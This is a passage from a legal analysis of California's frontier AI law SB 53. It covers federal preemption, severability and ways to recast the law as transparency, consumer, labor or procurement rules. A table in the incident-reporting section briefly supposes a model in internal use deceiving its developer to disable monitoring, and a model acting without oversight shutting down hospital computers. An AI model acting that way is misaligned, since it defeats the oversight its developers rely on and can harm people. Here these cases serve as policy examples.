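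CalCompute is the provision least likely to be preempted. Wiener described it as a place for research into safe AI, and the law's text also mentions innovation and wider access to computing. In either case, California would be providing its own computers without regulating anyone else's. A preemption question could arise only if CalCompute itself trained a frontier model, since the federal agency would control such training.

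### Does the framework duty regulate safety or only disclosure?

Lawyers could reasonably disagree about how to describe the framework at the center of SB 53. California sets no limit on what a model may do and names no safeguard that a developer must use. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The nuclear laws that courts struck down were more demanding. Minnesota set numerical limits on a reactor's discharges, and New York banned a disposal method that the NRC allowed.

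The developer can also change its framework. Suppose the framework promises that an outside laboratory will test any model with strong biological abilities before release. A competitor then releases a similar model, and the developer no longer wants to wait. SB 53 does not forbid it from removing the promise, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that many frontier developers already followed. On this view, California only holds companies to their own statements.

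A challenger would first point to the words "implement" and "comply with", which a pure disclosure law would not need. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a company without such protocols would have to create them before it could publish anything meaningful. The attorney general can then penalize a large developer for failing to follow them. Such a case would be about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, because a state lawyer would have to argue, for example, that the developer had tested a model less thoroughly than it promised in its framework.

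The law's supporters also expected it to affect safety decisions. Anthropic warned that without SB 53 developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete. Publicity could discourage a developer from weakening its framework even though the law permits the change. The threat of a penalty might also lead a developer to write a vaguer framework, which would affect safety in a way California did not intend.

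The developer writes its own rules, but that does not fully answer this. Entergy had signed the side agreement that contained Vermont's cask rules, yet Judge Droney still treated the arrangement as evidence that Vermont was regulating safety. California's position is somewhat better because Vermont negotiated the agreement with Entergy, while a frontier developer writes its framework alone and can revise it without the state's permission.

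Arguing that the duty to implement and comply with a framework is mild would help California mainly under the effect test, because the purpose test does not require a substantial effect. The duty would fail the purpose test because it has a safety aim and governs how a developer applies its safeguards to a frontier model. California would therefore probably lose on this duty even if a court agreed that the law left developers almost complete freedom.

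The duty to publish the framework is a closer question. If a developer had to publish its plan but faced no state penalty for departing from it, California could plausibly claim to regulate only disclosure. The challenger would cite *Locke* and reply that the state requires publication to make models safer. The challenger's position seems somewhat stronger, since nearly everything in the framework concerns catastrophic risk. But none of the nuclear cases described here involved a state that merely made an operator publish its own safety plan, so a court would have little direct guidance.

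### Which parts could stand if others fell

SB 53 provides that if a court finds one provision invalid, the others remain in force as long as they can work without it. The provisions are fairly easy to separate because the framework and reporting duties are in the Business and Professions Code, CalCompute is in the Government Code, and the whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code.

The bill's history also suggests that the legislature would have wanted the last two parts, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, on their own. An early analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53*, describes a bill made up of those two parts. Assembly amendments later added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, according to the final floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The Senate had approved the bill by 37 votes to none before those amendments.

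The whistleblower chapter depends on the framework chapter in a few places. It borrows the definitions of a foundation model and a frontier developer, which a court could leave in force because they impose no duties. It also protects employees who report violations of the framework chapter, but that protection would lose most of its value if the chapter's main duties were void. Employees would still be protected for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The clause that exempts their reports from California's public records law is in the framework chapter's section on incident reporting. A court that struck down that whole section could expose the reports to public requests, unless it preserved the exemption.

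Severing parts of the framework chapter would be harder but possible. A court could remove the words "implement" and "comply with" and the related penalty, leaving a duty to write and publish the framework. It could also remove the risk summaries from the transparency report and keep the basic facts, because the two are in separate paragraphs. SB 53 would need much less rewriting than the Washington statute that Judge McKeown declined to rescue in the Hanford case. But a court might doubt that the legislature wanted a transparency law that no longer covered catastrophic risk.

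### Challenges to SB 53 so far

As of early December 2026, it appears that no court has ruled on a preemption challenge to SB 53 and no federal agency has brought one. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The order suggested two main grounds for the lawsuits, the dormant Commerce Clause and preemption by existing federal regulations. The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9, 2026, and was the only agency to meet the order's March 11 deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

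xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Colorado on April 9 over the state's law against algorithmic discrimination, and the department asked to join the case two weeks later (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). This appears to have been the federal government's first attempt since the order to have a court invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado's law has little in common with SB 53, so the case is unlikely to settle whether a state may regulate catastrophic risk.

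A developer could also challenge SB 53 without relying on any federal AI statute. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* describes a lawsuit against AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, whose challengers argue that it unconstitutionally compels speech. A similar argument could threaten SB 53's requirement to publish a framework. If it succeeded, it would limit what any government could make developers publish, including a federal agency that had taken over AI safety.

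## Recasting frontier AI laws as transparency, consumer or labor rules

If Congress took over AI safety regulation, California could try to save SB 53 by giving it another purpose. The state had some success with this approach in 1976, when it passed a moratorium on new reactors on economic grounds as the alternative to a safety initiative. But a new purpose helps only with the purpose test. New York's findings about property values did not save its ban on radioactive discharges, because the ban directly affected how Holtec handled radiation. A recast AI law would have to address some harm other than catastrophe without controlling how developers manage catastrophic risk.

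The state might say that its law is meant to inform the public and investors, protect customers from false safety claims, protect whistleblowers' jobs, or protect the state's own money. No court has ruled on such a law under a federal AI statute, so the predictions below are inferences. They rest on the previous section's assumption that Congress has reserved frontier AI safety for the federal government but lets states regulate for other purposes.

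### *Gade* and laws with two purposes

Adding another purpose to SB 53's findings and leaving the rest of the law as it is would be the easiest change, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992) suggests that it would achieve little. In 1988 Illinois passed two acts on licensing workers at hazardous waste sites, with the stated aims "to promote job safety" and "to protect life, limb and property". Crane operators needed 4,000 hours of experience, or about 500 days, while federal rules required only three days in the field. A trade association of waste companies sued, arguing that the Occupational Safety and Health Act preempted the licensing rules because the Secretary of Labor had not approved them.

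The district judge was willing to uphold the experience requirement because skilled operators have fewer accidents, which also protects people who live nearby. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed its decision by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor wrote that a state rule does not escape preemption just because it "serves several objectives, rather than one", and that courts must also consider its effect on the subject Congress has reserved. Under her test, a rule that "directly, substantially, and specifically regulates" workplace safety is preempted even if it also benefits the public. Traffic and fire safety laws would generally survive because they treat workers simply as members of the public.

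In *Gade*, Justice O'Connor and three other justices found conflict preemption rather than field preemption, reasoning that Congress wanted employers to follow one set of safety rules and that extra state rules would obstruct that aim. Justice Kennedy, the fifth vote, thought the statute expressly preempted such rules. Justice Souter, dissenting for the other four, found no clear sign that Congress wanted to displace state rules that an employer could obey along with the federal ones. But he also quoted a treatise in which Laurence Tribe, who had argued *Pacific Gas* for California, called this kind of conflict preemption "similar in practical effect" to occupying a field.

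The reasoning about dual purposes had five votes, and O'Connor took the idea of a "direct and substantial" effect from *English*, a field preemption case. A court could therefore easily apply that reasoning to an occupied AI field. The main obstacle is that the workplace safety law has no purpose-based savings clause like section 274(k). Under a federal AI law with such a clause, a purpose other than safety could matter if it was the state's primary one, which is what the Second Circuit looked for in *Shumlin*. Even then, the state law would have to pass the effect test.

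*Gade* might also help courts interpret the untested phrase "specifically regulating" in the June House draft. O'Connor's test uses almost the same words and exempts laws that apply to everyone, which would support a fairly narrow reading of the phrase.

### Transparency for the public and investors

SB 53 is officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but much of the information it requires never reaches the public. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from the state's public records law. A statute meant to inform the public would have to publish this information or stop collecting it. It would also have to drop the duties to implement and comply with a framework, and it would have to require developers to disclose facts that people can use for ordinary decisions, such as how often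 a model makes serious errors and what happens to customers' data. The disclosures could cover catastrophic risk as one subject among many.

The independent harm is that people buy or invest in something they cannot properly assess. SB 53 currently does little for investors. The law does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage, so an incident that ruined a developer's shareholders but hurt nobody else would not qualify as a catastrophe. A version written to protect investors would cover any risk that could seriously reduce a company's value, including lawsuits and long outages. There would also be no obvious reason to exempt companies whose models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

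California might instead say that it wants evidence to inform future policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 this way, as a means of "generating more evidence about AI risks". This description is accurate, but it would be awkward in court. If only the federal government could make policy on catastrophic risk, California would have much less use for the evidence, though it could still use some of it to plan for emergencies or lobby Congress. The paper also describes government bodies verifying companies' claims about their risk management, which is close to the supervision that a federal agency would be doing.

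A general disclosure law would probably pass the purpose test. It would also have a good chance of passing the effect test, because a company can publish facts about its products without changing them. The more the law required companies to disclose about their safeguards against catastrophe, the more it would resemble the accident reporting that Washington State could not require of oil tankers in *Locke*. Any disclosure rule is also open to a free-speech challenge like the one against California's law on training data.

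### Consumer protection against false safety claims

SB 53 already bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To turn this into a consumer rule, California would extend it to every company that sells AI services and to every important claim about them, including those about accuracy, privacy and testing. It could also rely on its general laws against deceptive business practices. The rule would protect customers from paying for a quality the product lacks, whether or not anyone is injured.

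This framing does well under both the purpose and effect tests, because states have punished fraud in every kind of business and a company can correct a false statement without changing its model. Some violations would be difficult to prove, however. The state could use records and invoices to check a developer's claim that an outside laboratory tested its model for three weeks, but checking a claim that the model is "safe" would again raise the question of who may judge its dangers. California could reduce the problem by enforcing the rule mainly against statements about what a company has done.

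However, a rule against false claims does not require developers to disclose anything. A developer that published nothing about safety would comply, and one that feared a lawsuit might publish less. SB 53 has a milder version of this weakness. It requires developers to publish a safety framework, but Bullock complains that xAI satisfies it with a "barebones framework" that describes its precautions in general terms.

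### Redrafting the incident-reporting duty

The incident-reporting duty shows how much can be lost by changing a law's purpose. According to SB 53's findings, timely reports are essential for informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", so the duty would need a new rationale and new contents. Suppose California replaced it with a rule requiring anyone who sells an AI service to notify customers of a fault or security failure that has caused, or is likely to cause, them injury or financial loss. The seller would have 15 days from discovering the problem, as under SB 53.

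| Event | SB 53 | Consumer rule |
|---|---|---|
| A model in internal use deceives its developer to disable monitoring, materially increasing catastrophic risk | Report to the state | No notice, because nobody has bought the model |
| Thieves steal an unreleased model's weights and use them in an attack that injures people | Report to the state | No notice, because the victims are not customers |
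| A model acting without human oversight shuts down hospital computers, killing 60 patients | Report to the state | Notice only if the same fault is likely to harm customers |
| A model's error deletes customers' business records | No report | Notice to customers |

The consumer rule would probably survive preemption, because it would let customers stop using a faulty service or claim a refund without telling developers which safeguards to use. But it would not cover most of the events that SB 53 was written to cover. Police would get no 24-hour warning, and the Office of Emergency Services would receive no reports to summarize in the annual public report that SB 53 requires from January 2027.

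The rule would also reduce confidentiality. State officials can keep an incident report secret, but a notice to thousands of customers is effectively public, and criminals could learn from it about an unrepaired flaw. The rule would need an exception allowing the seller to delay notice until it had fixed the flaw.

California could try to restore what the consumer version left out by extending the notices to internal incidents and sending copies to the Office of Emergency Services. A challenger would then ask why a consumer rule covers products that no consumer can buy, and why an emergency agency needs the notices. The mismatch between the rule's stated purpose and its contents would count against California, as it did against Vermont in *Shumlin*.

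### Labor protection for whistleblowers

The labor framing has the best nuclear precedent. In *English*, the technician's retaliation claim survived a preemption challenge that considered both the purpose and the effect of the state law. The Court distinguished liability for safety violations from liability for conduct that "merely arises from allegations of safety violations", and SB 53's ban on retaliation clearly concerns the latter.

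The comparison is weaker when it comes to the laws' purposes. Unlike North Carolina's general law on emotional distress, SB 53's labor chapter has "Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models" in its title and protects only reports of catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53. An employee fired for reporting that a chatbot leaks medical records would have to rely on some other law.

Evidence of the legislature's aim supports the same conclusion. SB 53's findings describe whistleblower protections as "key instruments to increase transparency" and do not mention the harm retaliation does to workers. In a floor analysis, the California Legislature (2025) described the people protected as "employees reporting AI safety violations".

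The chapter's coverage is also narrow. An engineer outside the risk-management staff who came across the same danger would not qualify. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the late changes to the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. If California had mainly wanted to protect workers, it would have had little reason to leave most of them out. The state could answer that legislators often narrow a bill to get it passed, and that parts of the chapter look like ordinary labor law, such as the requirement that employers post notices of employees' rights, which Luskin (2025) welcomed in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

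If a court treated retaliation as an employment matter, the law's purpose would not count and the case would depend on its effect. In its effect, SB 53 goes further than the law in *English*, which required Vera English to prove extreme and outrageous conduct. An employee suing under SB 53 has to show only that a protected report contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. These rules make retaliation more expensive, but a developer can still avoid the expense by not retaliating.

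Court orders could cause more difficulty. SB 53 lets an employee seek a temporary order by showing reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Suppose a judge orders a developer to reinstate an employee whose job includes access to model weights, and the federal agency strictly limits that access. The developer could cite *Boldt*, in which a disability claim against a nuclear operator was preempted because it interfered with federal rules on who could enter protected areas. California could avoid this conflict by limiting the employee to pay and damages whenever federal rules governed access to the job.

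A redraft that did not mention AI would be safer from preemption. California already has a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves in force for employees whom the AI chapter's narrow definition does not cover. Bullock notes that state laws, including California's, protect employees who report violations of federal law. An engineer who told the government that a developer had broken a federal AI safety rule would therefore have some protection even if all of SB 53 were preempted.

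The gap is in protection for employees who report dangers that break no law. Bullock considers this protection crucial because a developer might create a serious risk while doing nothing illegal. SB 53 covers these reports if the danger is catastrophic. California could instead protect any employee, in any industry, who reports a substantial danger to the public. The law would address the loss of a job or career for speaking up, a harm that is much the same at a hospital or a chemical plant as at an AI company. Its purpose would therefore be close to that of North Carolina's law, and its general application would also help it under *Gade*. It would also protect more AI workers than SB 53 does. The drawback is mainly political, since every large employer in California would have a reason to oppose it.

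A federal whistleblower provision would not necessarily displace that law. The Court in *English* observed that a federal remedy, even a detailed one, does not by itself imply that Congress has removed state remedies. The June House draft would have protected only reports of federal violations, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft also lacked SB 53's requirements for notices and an anonymous reporting channel. A state law protecting other reports would add to that draft without contradicting it.

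But whistleblower protection cannot replace the rest of SB 53. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition opposed trading state AI laws for federal whistleblower protections, warning that employees would be reporting conduct that no longer violated any law. That is a good objection if Congress only bans state regulation. It is weaker if Congress replaces state duties with federal ones, because employees would then have federal violations to report and an agency able to act on them.

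### State finances and procurement

California also buys AI. It could require its agencies to buy only from developers that report failures in the systems they sell to the state, let the state inspect their test results, and repay its losses. These terms would address harm to the state as a customer, such as a faulty system paying benefits to the wrong people. A developer that disliked the terms could decline the contract.

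The Supreme Court has allowed states to manage their own purchases but not to use them to regulate. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), it held that Wisconsin could not refuse to buy from companies because they had repeatedly violated federal labor law. In 1993 it allowed a Massachusetts agency to set labor terms for contractors cleaning up Boston Harbor, because the agency was acting as a private owner might. Both cases concerned labor law, but they suggest a limit on what states can require when they buy AI. California could probably demand test results for the model it was buying. A term requiring the developer to follow a state-approved safety plan for all its models would look much more like regulation, and might be preempted because of both its purpose and its effect.

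Procurement rules would therefore preserve only a small part of SB 53. They would not apply to a developer that sold nothing to the state, and they would do little about models that companies use only internally.

Protecting the state budget more directly would be riskier. California might require developers to carry insurance or pay into an emergency response fund, arguing that taxpayers would otherwise bear the cost of a disaster. That cost would be real, but Vermont's similar argument about dismantling costs failed in *Shumlin*, and a federal AI agency could, like the NRC, make companies set money aside. A payment that rose with a model's assessed danger would also directly affect decisions about safety. An ordinary tax on company profits would avoid that effect but would not specifically address catastrophic risk.

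### Evasion and genuine state interests

Opponents would call this recasting evasion. Bullock doubts that courts would let states escape preemption through "creative legislative drafting". In *Gade*, the Seventh Circuit likewise said that Illinois could not regulate workers' safety "under the guise of environmental regulation". California would have a particularly weak case if it amended SB 53 soon after Congress acted, because the 2025 legislative record would still show a concern with safety. Its legislators might appear to be looking for "another word for safety", as Vermont's had.

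The state could reply that it has always had reasons to punish fraud, protect employees and spend public money carefully. Those reasons would remain even if no AI model could ever kill 50 people. Members of Congress have accepted this. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said the June draft would preserve general labor protections and common-law remedies. A legislature that replaces a forbidden aim with a permitted one is also obeying federal law, even if federal law prompted the change.

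Which side is right should depend on the details of the new law. A rule that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sends reports to an emergency agency would be hard to explain as consumer protection. A law protecting every California employee who reports a serious danger is easy to see as a labor law. The evasion charge is therefore strong against a relabeled SB 53 but weak against general laws that happen to cover AI companies.

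California could pass those general laws now, while there is no federal field preemption to evade. Courts and agencies may be more willing to believe the stated purpose of a general law if the state passed the law long before the dispute, as the ocean protection law in the Pilgrim dispute suggests.
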